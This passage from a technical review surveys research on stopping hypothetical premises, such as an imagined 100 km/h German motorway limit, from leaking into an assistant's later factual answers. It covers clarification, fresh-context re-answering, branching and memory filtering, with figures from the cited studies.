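Berant and colleagues' model also learned to ask more selectively. On financial questions, it asked for clarification on 43 percent of ambiguous questions and 21 percent of clear ones. Its accuracy was 65.7 on the ambiguous questions and 79.5 on the clear ones, compared with 52.3 and 71.5 for the same base model answering directly. The 21 percent is an average over several penalties for asking, including zero, so some of those questions lost the model no points. The trained model asked less as the penalty rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had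 only a prompt stating the penalties, went from asking 24 percent of the time to 50 percent as the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20 points. A developer therefore can't assume that writing *L₁*, *L₂* and *a* into a system message will make a model follow the rule.

Asking doesn't have to make conversations longer. In *SpeakRL* (2025), training a model to ask improved its success on MultiWOZ tasks and shortened the dialogues. Most of these experiments used simulated users who knew what they wanted and answered accurately. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes a study with human participants. In that study, training improved the results and roughly halved the assistant's token use, mainly by shortening its internal reasoning.

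### Flagging a premise, and the missing test

A user can also build the assumed limit into a later question without mentioning it. "Why does the drive take nearly six hours?" makes sense within the plan, but the user may have forgotten that the figure is hypothetical. Labelling the answer "under the limit you assumed" works whether or not the user remembers, and it avoids correcting them.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models flag such built-in assumptions when they are false, in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. They wrote 882 questions in German that took a false claim about a political party for granted, such as whether voters resented a position the party doesn't hold. They also asked directly whether the claims were true, to separate missing knowledge from a failure to correct the claim. All three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, had difficulty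 rejecting the false assumptions. The users in this test appear to believe the claims, so they need a correction, whereas after a hypothetical the label is usually enough.

No published study appears to measure whether asking reduces carryover from hypotheticals. An experiment in *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) comes close to measuring the carryover itself. It gave models a counterfactual statement, such as one that made some animals vegetarian, and then a sentence that explicitly returned to reality. Most of the models only slightly reduced their preference for the word that fitted the counterfactual. These early models were completing sentences and could not ask which frame applied.

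A direct test could give a simulated user a hidden intention to ask about either the real world or the imaginary one, and let the assistant ask which before it answers. The test should score the final answer as well as the decision to ask, because a model told "in reality" may still reply "5.85 hours". The game characters similarly leaked facts that the same models could identify as off limits.

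## Answering again without the earlier conversation

If a user imagines a drive with a 100 km/h speed limit and later asks what the limit is "in reality", the answer may still be based on the premise, because the imaginary drive is still in the context. The assistant can avoid this by putting the question to the model again in a fresh context without the imaginary drive. But many questions make little sense outside their conversation, so a program has to rewrite them first, which can bring the premise back.

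### From the question to the second answer

Suppose the user finishes the imaginary plan and writes, "I'm really doing this drive tomorrow. When should my friend expect me?" The assistant could handle this in five steps:

1. Detect that the question is sincere. Here "really" and "tomorrow" are good clues.
2. Rewrite it so that it makes sense on its own: "I'm driving 585 km from Munich to Berlin tomorrow, leaving at 9:00. When will I arrive?"
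3. Answer the rewritten question in a fresh context. At the advisory speed of 130 km/h, ignoring breaks and traffic, the answer is 13:30.
4. Compare this with the answer the model gives inside the conversation, which may be 14:51.
5. Reconcile the two and send the user one reply.

If the answers match, the assistant can usually send either. If they differ, the fresh answer may still be wrong. For example, the user may have mentioned that the car on the real trip has a roof box that limits it to 110 km/h, which means arriving at 14:19. If the rewritten question leaves out the roof box, the fresh answer of 13:30 is wrong too. The assistant therefore has to find out which earlier statements explain the difference. It should ignore any that the user only supposed, but if any are facts, it should add them to the question and ask again.

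A model that rereads the whole conversation to settle this also rereads the premise, so it would be safer to give it only the two answers and a list of what the user has stated as fact. A record with scope labels could supply that list.

The assistant must answer questions asked within a hypothetical or fiction using the earlier conversation. In a fresh context, it would answer "when do we arrive if we leave at ten?" without the limit that the user wants it to apply. This remedy therefore preserves legitimate hypotheticals only if the detection in step 1 is reliable.

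### How the rewriter can copy the premise

The rewriter has to read the conversation to find out what "this drive" refers to, so it also reads the premise. The table shows one good rewrite and three bad ones.

| Rewritten question | Answer in a fresh context | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| I'm driving 585 km from Munich to Berlin tomorrow, leaving at 9:00. When will I arrive? | 13:30 | None |
| With the 100 km/h limit on German motorways, when will I reach Berlin, 585 km away, if I leave at 9:00 tomorrow? | 14:51 | Contains the premise |
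| My drive to Berlin takes 5 hours 51 minutes. If I leave at 9:00 tomorrow, when will I arrive? | 14:51 | Contains a conclusion drawn from the premise |
| When should my friend expect me tomorrow? | No useful answer | Omits the route and departure time |

A premise copied into the new question can do more harm there than in the old conversation, because the word "suppose" is gone and the limit now looks like a fact. The comparison in step 4 won't reveal the mistake, because both answers are 14:51 and the assistant takes their agreement as confirmation.

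A developer can test for copying by changing the premise. The rewritten version of a sincere question should contain the same information if the user instead supposes a limit of 160 km/h. A rewrite that mentions 160 km/h, or a drive of 3 hours 39 minutes, depends on the premise. This test also catches the third rewrite in the table, even though it never mentions a limit.

Even occasional copying matters. In the earlier invented test, carryover was 28 points and frame compliance 90 percent with no remedy. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the sincere questions and the rewriter copies the premise into a share *r* of those. Assume that a clean rewrite removes all carryover and that a question with the premise in it always gets the premise's answer. Because 2 percent of answers matched the premise by accident anyway, each copied premise counts for 98 points:

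carryover = 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × *r* × 98 = 2.8 + 88.2*r*

Carryover is 2.8 points if the rewriter never copies the premise and 11.6 points if it copies it a tenth of the time. If it copies the premise about 29 percent of the time, carryover returns to 28 points, and the developer pays for several extra model calls without any benefit. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since a good model may object to a copied premise because Germany has no general limit. If the detector also sends 5 percent of in-frame questions to a fresh context, frame compliance falls to 85.5 percent.

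### System 2 Attention

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) proposed an early version of this remedy in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They argued that language models give weight to much of their context even when it is irrelevant, and that each repetition of a phrase makes it more likely to appear again. In the motorway conversation, each mention of "the 100 limit" would then make another more likely.

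Their method calls the model twice. In the first call it rewrites the input *x* as a cleaner version *x′*, and in the second it produces the answer *y* from *x′* alone:

x′ ~ S2A(x)

y ~ LLM(x′)

The symbol ~ means that the model generates the text on its left from the input on its right. For factual questions, the first prompt instructed the model to extract the unbiased part of the user's text and separate the background from the question.

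Weston and Sukhbaatar tried this with Llama 2 70B on 200 trivia prompts, many of which included a hesitant opinion. One user asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed and made up a history of Depp in the band. With the suggestion removed, it correctly named Keanu Reeves. Overall accuracy rose from 62.8 to 80.3 percent, close to the 82.0 percent it reached when the prompts contained no opinions.

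The method also removed correct suggestions, so the model lost their help. Removing too much does little harm in trivia but would do serious harm in a hypothetical. A rewriter told to leave out whatever the user merely thinks could also delete "suppose the limit is 100" from a request to plan a drive.

Weston and Sukhbaatar also describe a variant that keeps the original text and adds the cleaned version after it. This protects against losing something important, but they warn that the irrelevant material can still affect the answer. For the same reason, asking a clean question at the end of the old conversation cannot replace asking it in a fresh context.

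Later systems applied the idea to whole conversations. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that condenses the chat history in the background. It cut the number of tokens by up to 72 percent in ten-turn dialogues, and accuracy stayed the same or improved across tests with 13 models. Unlike a fresh context, though, a condensed history can still contain the hypothetical premise. If the condenser classifies the 100 km/h limit as essential, which it was during the planning, the limit will still be in the context when the user asks the sincere question.

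### How much a long conversation costs

Much of the evidence that models do better without the earlier conversation comes from ordinary tasks without hypotheticals. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39 percent lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once.

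The models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the splitting itself wasn't the cause. They had become somewhat less capable, as their scores in the best runs fell by about 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer even after the user supplied the real details. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Such a guess resembles a premise the user never agreed to, and the model later rereads it as part of the conversation, as it does the arrival time of 14:51.

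Laban and colleagues then tested whether repeating the user's messages would help. A *recap* restated all the pieces in one final message, while a *snowball* repeated all the earlier pieces each time the user added a new one. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time | With a recap | With a snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
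| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the drop in the models' scores. Scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than with the single message, even though the recap contained the same information and came after several other chances to get the answer right. The main difference was that the earlier conversation remained in the context. This is fairly good evidence that restating a request clearly in the same chat is less effective than restating it in a new one.

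After a hypothetical, a recap could make things worse because it repeats what the user has said, including "suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit", immediately before the sincere question. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. That is good advice for a coding task, but a user who has posed hypotheticals would need to delete them from the summary first.

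The 39 percent drop is also a poor guide to how often hypothetical or fictional premises affect later factual answers, because it comes from tasks where the model had to combine details from many messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse over several turns on a translation task, where they could translate each message's sentences separately. A question like "What's the real speed limit?" can also be answered on its own, so an earlier conversation might interfere with it much less.

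Newer models still lose performance over several turns. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5 in tests with the same kind of split instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that Luna's answers lost an average of 5.4 points over several turns even when the system retrieved documents for it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users revise their request partway through, which is closer to replacing a premise, and found that accuracy fell by up to about 30 percent compared with single-turn versions of the same problems.

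### Is the problem the history or the unclear request?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. People leave things out and phrase requests in their own ways, and a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean. In their notation, *C* is the conversation, *I* a possible intention and *R* the response:

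P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor on the right is how likely the model is to give that response if it knows the intention. The second is how likely the model is to infer that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second factor and argue that larger models won't fix it because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

Their remedy is a *mediator*, a model that reads the conversation and writes a complete request for the assistant. Another model derives the mediator's rewriting rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6 to 73.9 and GPT-5.2's from 48.5 to 72.6. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7 with an added summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation.

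These results don't settle which explanation is right, because either of two changes could have produced the improvement. The mediator clarifies the user's intention, and it also removes the history, since the assistant receives the mediator's request in place of the conversation. The claim that information is missing also fits the benchmark poorly, because the simulated user has revealed every piece by the end. When models received those pieces in one message, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction.

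For hypotheticals, either explanation is plausible, depending on the case. If a user asks only "What's the speed limit?", the model may misinterpret the user's intention. If the user writes "In reality, what's the speed limit?" and gets "100 km/h", the intention was clear, so the earlier conversation is more likely the cause. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by making the question explicit in one condition and removing the earlier conversation in another.

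A mediator could easily copy a premise under the rules that Liu and colleagues print. Under one rule, the mediator collects all the numerical values and contextual details that the user has provided, and ignores the assistant's replies and "speculative examples". The user provided the 100 km/h limit. A careful model might classify it as speculative, but the rule doesn't define the term. Under another rule, the mediator removes conversational phrases such as "actually" and "by the way", so it might also remove "suppose" and keep the number.

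### Leaving out only part of the conversation

A developer could keep some of the history and remove the parts most likely to mislead. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations about subjects such as maths, coding, education and creative writing. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models with the full history and with four reduced versions, and had GPT-5 judge the replies.

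Their reduced contexts would leave very different parts of the motorway conversation, as the next table shows.

| Context | What would remain of the imaginary drive |
|---|---|
| Full history | The premise and every conclusion |
| User's messages only | "Suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit" and later mentions of "the 100 limit" |
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | The premise, and probably "you'll arrive at 14:51" |
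| Last exchange only | Nothing if it was about luggage, but perhaps "the 100 limit" without "suppose" |
| Current message only | Nothing, but the real route and departure time are gone as well |

One-sentence summaries worked best and often did better than the full history. Keeping only the last exchange was often enough too. Keeping only the user's messages made the replies slightly worse, though the replies stayed on topic about as well. When Huang and colleagues deleted everything except the current message, quality fell substantially.

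The main argument against answering every question in an empty chat is that many questions depend on the earlier conversation. Huang and colleagues estimate that only 36.4 percent of the later messages were self-contained. A developer who sent the rest to a fresh context without rewriting them would remove the premise along with everything else the user was referring to.

Some errors come from the assistant's own earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for turning complex data into a simpler map, and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. When the model could see its earlier reply, it copied a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code and caused a bug, but it wrote correct code without that reply. In another case, a user moved a story to a new place, and the model confused the new place with the old one.

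An automatic check flagged errors of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. When Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, every error in the three most common categories disappeared, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than the length of the context.

Some of those errors might have disappeared on any second attempt. Li and colleagues checked for this in their study of split instructions, using 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B that had gone badly. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.358 higher when they replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" than when they regenerated the final answer from the unchanged history.

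Over a much larger and less selective set of 2,973 conversations, the average gain was only 0.027. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the model's replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Removing them helped a great deal in tasks that involved choosing software functions and hurt in tasks that involved writing code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on average without its replies.

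Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, about 32 percent of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 58 percent changed nothing and 11 percent made it worse. A reply's distance from the final question made almost no difference. A program that removed only the latest replies could therefore miss the one that first gave 14:51.

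Removing only the assistant's replies closes one route for carryover, but the premise remains because it came from the user. A model that reads only the user's messages still has the limit, the distance and the departure time, so it can work out 14:51 again. Removing only the replies is therefore good for frame compliance, but it won't stop a premise from affecting the answer to a sincere question.

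### Detecting when to start again

Starting again for every message would be slow and expensive, so a system needs a trigger. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use the model's own uncertainty. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Entropy* measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here *v* runs over all possible tokens. ERGO averages this value over a reply and compares it with the average for the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one prompt, answers it in a fresh context, and continues the conversation from there.

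On the tasks from Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 75.6 with ERGO, compared with 51.4 without it, 66.3 with a recap and 79.2 when it received the full instruction at once. But ERGO restarted GPT-4o's conversations only about once every 51 pieces, and an average question had about six. If those averages are representative, ERGO restarted the conversation for roughly one question in eight or nine, which is too few to explain a gain of 24 points. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations, so another difference between the experiments may have contributed.

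A comparison using Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence for ERGO's trigger. When the task was choosing software functions, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 restarts. Restarting at random gained 4.5 points and restarting at fixed intervals gained 8.5, and both used more restarts. Each task had only 50 questions.

Uncertainty is probably a poor signal for carryover. If a model must choose between "100" and "no" at some point in its reply and gives each a probability of 50 percent, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If forty messages about the imaginary drive have pushed "100" to 95 percent, the entropy is only 0.20, so the worse carryover is less likely to trigger a restart. When ERGO does restart, it builds the new prompt from the user's messages, which contain the premise. Khalid and colleagues also warn that rewriting too often can lose or distort important details.

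Huang and colleagues built a filter that decides before each reply whether the model needs its earlier answers. It estimates the probability that the full history would give a better reply, then subtracts a penalty for the length of the history:

score = P(full history is better) − λ × relative length

The constant λ sets how much weight saving tokens gets. If the score is high enough, the model receives the full history. Otherwise it receives only the user's messages. The filter kept more than 99 percent of the performance of always using the full history, with 87 percent as many tokens. A simpler rule left out the assistant's replies whenever the user asked for something new.

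However, a user can change the topic or leave the hypothetical without doing the other. "Where should we stop for lunch?" moves from speed to food but may still be about the imaginary drive, while "What's the limit really?" stays on speed but is about the actual law. A detector that looks for new topics could therefore remove the premise when the user still needs it for the lunch stop, and keep it for the question about the law. Training a detector for hypotheticals would require examples labelled as sincere or as part of the hypothetical, including many where the topic stays the same.

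### Running the hypothetical in a branch

A user who knows that a hypothetical is coming can keep it out of the main conversation altogether. In *branching*, the user makes a copy of the conversation, explores the hypothetical in the copy and returns to the original, which has never contained the premise. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, describe a system called ContextBranch, modelled on the tools that programmers use to manage versions of their code. It has four operations:

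- *Checkpoint* saves the conversation as it stands, for example after the user has given the real route and the 9:00 departure.
- *Branch* creates a separate copy from that point, where the user can suppose the 100 km/h limit.
- *Switch* moves between copies and gives the model only the messages in the current one.
- *Inject* copies chosen messages from one branch to another, such as a useful tip about where to refuel.

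This arrangement can protect both measures. In the branch, the model has the premise and all the earlier facts, so it can reason about the imaginary drive as usual. In the main conversation, it has the route and the departure time but not the imaginary limit. No program has to rewrite the question or determine which details belong to the hypothetical.

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari tested ContextBranch on 30 software-engineering scenarios. In each, a developer described a problem, explored three unrelated ideas and then asked a final question about the original problem. The ordinary version kept all of this in one conversation, while the branched version gave each idea its own branch. GPT-4 wrote the replies and also scored them from 1 to 10, without being told which version they came from.

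With branching, the average score rose 2.5 percent, from 8.46 to 8.67. Most of the gain came from replies that stayed on topic and made better use of the relevant background. Accuracy, which matters most for carryover, hardly changed, rising from 9.03 to 9.07. Scores improved in 20 scenarios, stayed the same in nine and fell in one.

By design, branching removed the 18 messages about the three ideas, which cut the context for the final question from 31 messages to 13, or by 58.1 percent. The small gain in accuracy doesn't show that branching would do little for hypotheticals, because the side discussions in these scenarios were mostly irrelevant and didn't supply a false answer to the final question. GPT-4 also scored near the top of the scale without branching.

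Injecting messages into the main conversation can undo the separation. ContextBranch checks whether an assistant's message conflicts with the conversation it is entering, but Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari treat user messages as always safe because they add new information. Injecting the user message "With the 100 limit, can we reach Leipzig by one?" would bring the premise into the main conversation without the word "suppose". An assistant's message giving an arrival time of 14:51 might pass the check if nothing in the main conversation contradicts it.

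Branching also doesn't help if the user asks the sincere question inside the branch. The assistant could go back to the checkpoint and answer from there. This would often be better than an empty chat, because the checkpoint still contains the real route and departure time. The checkpoint would lack any real facts the user mentioned after branching, so the rewriting step would still have to supply those. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari didn't test this combination.

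### Who decides when to branch

Many people won't think to branch before writing "suppose", and copying a conversation by hand is tedious. Before building CanvasConvo, a branching chat interface, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues studied how eight experienced users worked with ordinary chatbots (*Conversations in Space*, 2026). Seven had trouble exploring an alternative without losing the earlier context or cluttering the conversation. One said moving everything to a new chat took about five minutes each time.

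Amin and colleagues then gave CanvasConvo to 24 people for five days. It shows the same conversation as an ordinary chat and as a map of its branches. Participants mostly wrote in the chat and used the map to find and compare earlier ideas, but some had difficulty telling which context a branch had kept. That confusion would be risky after a hypothetical, because a user who believes they are back in the real plan, but is still in the imaginary one, has no reason to doubt an arrival time of 14:51. A permanent heading such as "Imaginary 100 km/h limit" would show them which plan they are in.

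An assistant could also suggest branches itself. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a system that looks for a conversation drifting from its current path and proposes a new branch. It can also suggest going back when a side discussion seems finished. The user has to approve either change, and can also exclude individual messages from what the model reads. In the motorway example, the user could exclude the supposition and keep the fuel stop.

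Requiring the user's approval protects against over-correction, because the assistant can't remove a premise just by misjudging a question, but it also adds an interruption. Phrases like "suppose" and "let's write a story" are probably easier to detect than gradual drift, so an assistant could offer a branch when the hypothetical or story begins. A novelist who works in one long story would want to turn those offers off.

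Some products already have basic tools for answering without the earlier conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI added an option to ChatGPT that opens a new chat from a chosen message in an existing one. To keep a hypothetical out of the new chat, the user has to choose a message from before it was introduced, since branching from the latest reply copies the hypothetical too. Coding assistants such as Claude Code let users clear the conversation, which removes the premise, or compact it into a summary, which may preserve it.

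In a new chat or a branch, a hypothetical premise can still affect later answers through memory, unless the user runs the hypothetical in a temporary chat that bypasses memory.

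## Filtering what assistants store and retrieve as memory

Two months after planning the imaginary drive, the user opens a new chat and asks when to leave Munich for a meeting in Berlin. If the product saved "the user's route has a 100 km/h limit" and adds that note to the new chat, the assistant may allow 5 hours 51 minutes for a drive that takes about four and a half hours. A developer can try to prevent this when the product writes the note, when it selects notes for the new chat, or when it tells the model how to treat them.

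### From a supposition to a stored fact

A *writer*, usually a language model, extracts short notes from the conversation. A *store* keeps them, and a *retriever* later picks the ones that seem relevant to a new message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, now common, that skips the retriever and puts all the notes into the system message. According to the paper, ChatGPT can write notes after any message, and Claude can write them at the end of a session.

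The writer shortens what the user said and can easily drop the word "suppose". It might turn "Suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit" into "User is planning a Munich–Berlin drive with a 100 km/h limit". That note is misleading, but it still mentions a plan. When the product later merges it with other notes about the user's travel, it can become "The user's route has a 100 km/h limit", and nothing in the store shows that the limit was hypothetical.

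Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built *HaluMem* to find out which step introduces errors of this general kind. Most earlier tests checked only the final answer. If *D* is the dialogue, *E* extraction, *U* updating, *R* retrieval, *A* the answering model and *q* a question, then

answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q)

and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which function failed. HaluMem therefore supplies the correct notes, the correct updates and the correct answers separately. It has two sets of long conversations, each with about 15,000 labelled notes and 3,500 questions. Existing memory systems tended to make and accumulate errors during extraction and updating, and these errors then spread to the answers. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. An arrival time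 of 14:51 in an assistant's reply could enter memory in the same way.

Neither HaluMem's published examples nor its three tasks deal with suppositions. The closest direct evidence concerns hearsay. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, ten tentative remarks, such as one saying that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both products turned all ten into flat statements that Alice had administrator access. A control system that stored each message word for word did not do this to any of them.

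Storing messages verbatim would preserve "suppose" too, but it wouldn't help with follow-ups that mention only "the 100 limit".

### Deciding what to write

An assistant could avoid saving anything invented. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, has rules like this for non-literal speech. If a user complains that "my boss is a vampire", the agent must not store a fact about vampires. But the rules don't cover "suppose the limit is 100", which is neither a joke nor a metaphor, and they make a user's explicit statements strong candidates for long-term memory. A developer would have to add suppositions to the kinds of speech the rules exclude.

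A ban on storing invented facts would also hurt people who want to reuse their premises in later chats. A novelist might spend six months on a story in which Berlin is a seaport, and an assistant that discards this premise will treat the city as inland in each new chat. This over-correction is a good reason to save premises with a label marking them as fictional or hypothetical.

*FACTWASH*, a tool by Kwon (2026), compares each new memory note with the text it came from and flags notes that have dropped a hedge, a source or a condition. It flagged the notes that unmodified mem0 wrote from five of eight pieces of hedged hearsay. The check for conditions matters most for hypothetical premises, but it is fairly weak. On expert-annotated text, it found 67 percent of the conditional wordings, and 61 percent of its detections were correct. Adding words to its list of conditional wordings didn't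 help, because a word like "assuming" also appears in phrases such as "assuming command".

Long hypotheticals would be harder still, because the tool matches a note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. For the note "the user's route has a 100 km/h limit", that sentence could easily be a follow-up without "if" or "suppose", in which case the tool would find no dropped condition.

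Asking the model that writes the notes to preserve each claim's status works better than one might expect. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven sets of writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven language models. Each test conversation contained a claim that the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report of where the user lives. In 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, the model recorded some of these claims as if they were facts from the user.

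On average, 17.8 percent of the claims lost their status when they were stored in memory. Only 8.2 percent were stored with their status intact, and the memory writers left out the other 74 percent, so much of the apparent safety came from omitting claims. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something to keep, the share that lost its status rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent. It fell to 9.9 percent when they added an instruction to preserve who had made the claim, how, with what certainty and with whose endorsement, and the writers still kept 82.5 percent of the claims. A similar instruction about suppositions seems well worth trying, though nobody has reported testing one.

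The status must then survive later shortening. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the status either in brackets after the claim, as in "(per Y; unconfirmed)", or on labelled lines for source and certainty. A model then compressed each claim along with seven others into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the status of 30.3 percent of the labelled claims and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved 56.1 and 40.8 percent. The difference for Haiku was almost the same in a second set of 60 claims, for which a prediction was published in advance.

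Those limits are very tight, and at looser ones the format mattered little. Full sentences such as "This came from Y. It is unconfirmed." did about as well as labels. Simply making the note longer did not reliably help. The motorway note would need a new value on its certainty line, because Kwon's format has only "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" and "unverified". Claims with conflicting sources also did badly in this format, since each line holds one entry. A 9:00 departure that belongs to both the imaginary plan and a real one would probably be safer as two notes.

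Labelling the limit doesn't label a separate note worked out from it, such as "Munich–Berlin takes 5 hours 51 minutes". The store also needs to link conclusions to their premises, as a dependency map does. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested this for agents that save verdicts about their work. When the writer had recorded what each verdict was based on, using those records was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37 percent fewer verification calls in the main setting.

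### Can a consistency check catch a consistent fiction?

Another kind of filter asks whether the conversation supports a proposed note at all. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a language model rate that support several times from 0 to 1. With *m* as the proposed note, *c* as the source text and *sₖ* as the *k*-th rating, the score is

p̂(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The gate stores the note if the score reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. They tested the method on LoCoMo and MSC, two collections of existing conversations. To these they added false versions of facts with one detail changed, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. They also used a synthetic collection with short, unambiguous source texts. Half the candidate facts in each collection were false. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

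| Collection | False facts among those stored, no gate | False facts among those stored, with gate | Correct facts stored, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 50 pairs of facts | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC, 41 pairs | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic, 1,000 pairs | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |

The gate rejected 42 percent of the correct facts from LoCoMo, mostly because people had stated them indirectly or spread them over many messages. Other models were better at keeping false facts out (Llama 3.3 70B reduced the share of false LoCoMo facts accepted to 19 percent) but still rejected about a third or more of the correct ones. Rating a fact five times takes roughly a third of a second. A faster version, which uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from one pass, did well on the synthetic texts but less well on real conversations.

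The gate's prompt rules out outside knowledge, so the gate measures only whether the source supports the note. This is a problem for hypotheticals, because forty messages about an imaginary drive strongly support the note "the limit is 100 km/h". A fiction told without contradictions should score close to the maximum, and it would score higher than a muddled account of a real trip.

The gate can catch the premise only if the source text shows that it is hypothetical. If the text includes "Suppose German motorways had a 100 km/h limit", an attentive model should give the note a low rating because the sentence doesn't assert the limit. If the source text is a later stretch of the plan, it contains no sign that the limit is hypothetical. In the tests on real conversations, the gate also checked whether existing memories supported a note. Once a false note was stored, it could help later false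 notes pass, and a true statement that Germany has no general limit might fail because it contradicts them.

Letting the model use outside knowledge would fix the motorway case, since German traffic law is public. It wouldn't help with "suppose my flight is two hours late" or "imagine I live in Hamburg", because the model has no independent knowledge of the flight or the user's address.

### Keeping events apart from facts

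The error in the motorway note can also be described as a confusion of types, because the writer turned an event, the planning session, into a general fact. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that turning events into general facts usually depends on developers' rules or a model's summaries, and calls both fragile and hard to validate.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) stores different types of memory separately. A model splits each conversation into small notes and assigns each note to one of three stores: *semantic* for stable facts, *episodic* for events and *procedural* for rules of behaviour. It then checks the conversation once for anything it missed. New notes can update or replace only notes in their own store, and a graph records how notes in different stores relate.

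At retrieval, a model weights each store by its estimated usefulness for the question and divides the available places in proportion. If there are 20 places and the weights are 0.7 for facts, 0.2 for events and 0.1 for rules, the system retrieves 14 notes from the fact store, 4 from the event store and 2 from the rule store. It then follows the graph to related notes and ranks the results again, with a penalty for distance.

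Ha and colleagues first examined errors on LoCoMo. When a model answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, the error came from writing to memory 97.7 percent of the time. When the conversation did contain the answer and the model got it wrong, the error came from retrieving from memory 63.8 percent of the time. On HaluMem, MemGuard scored 89.53 percent on a measure of avoiding false memories, a reported improvement of 28.27 percent, and 71.49 percent on correct updates. On LoCoMo it remained competitive while retrieving 21 percent fewer tokens of memory. A product using MemGuard has to run a model to split, check, link and compare the notes before storing them.

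MemGuard has no category for suppositions, but its episodic store could sensibly hold "the user planned an imaginary drive with a 100 km/h limit". A question about traffic law should then draw mainly on the semantic store, while "what was that trip we planned?" would draw on the episodic one. This works only if the writer files the premise correctly, and a limit on German motorways closely resembles a stable fact. The graph could also retrieve the imaginary drive through a link to a note about the user's real trips to Berlin.

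### What PersistBench measured

Even a true and properly stored memory can be wrong to use for a particular question. PersistBench tests this with 500 samples, each containing four to 16 memories and one question. In 200 samples, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life should not affect the answer. In another 200, the memories contain the user's beliefs or attributes, and the question calls for an objective answer. The remaining 100 require using the memories, so a model can't succeed by ignoring them all.

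Across 18 models, the median failure rates were 53 percent for irrelevant memories, 97.8 percent for stored beliefs and 16.5 percent for useful memories. The table gives the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Irrelevant memory affects answer | Stored belief biases answer | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
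| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
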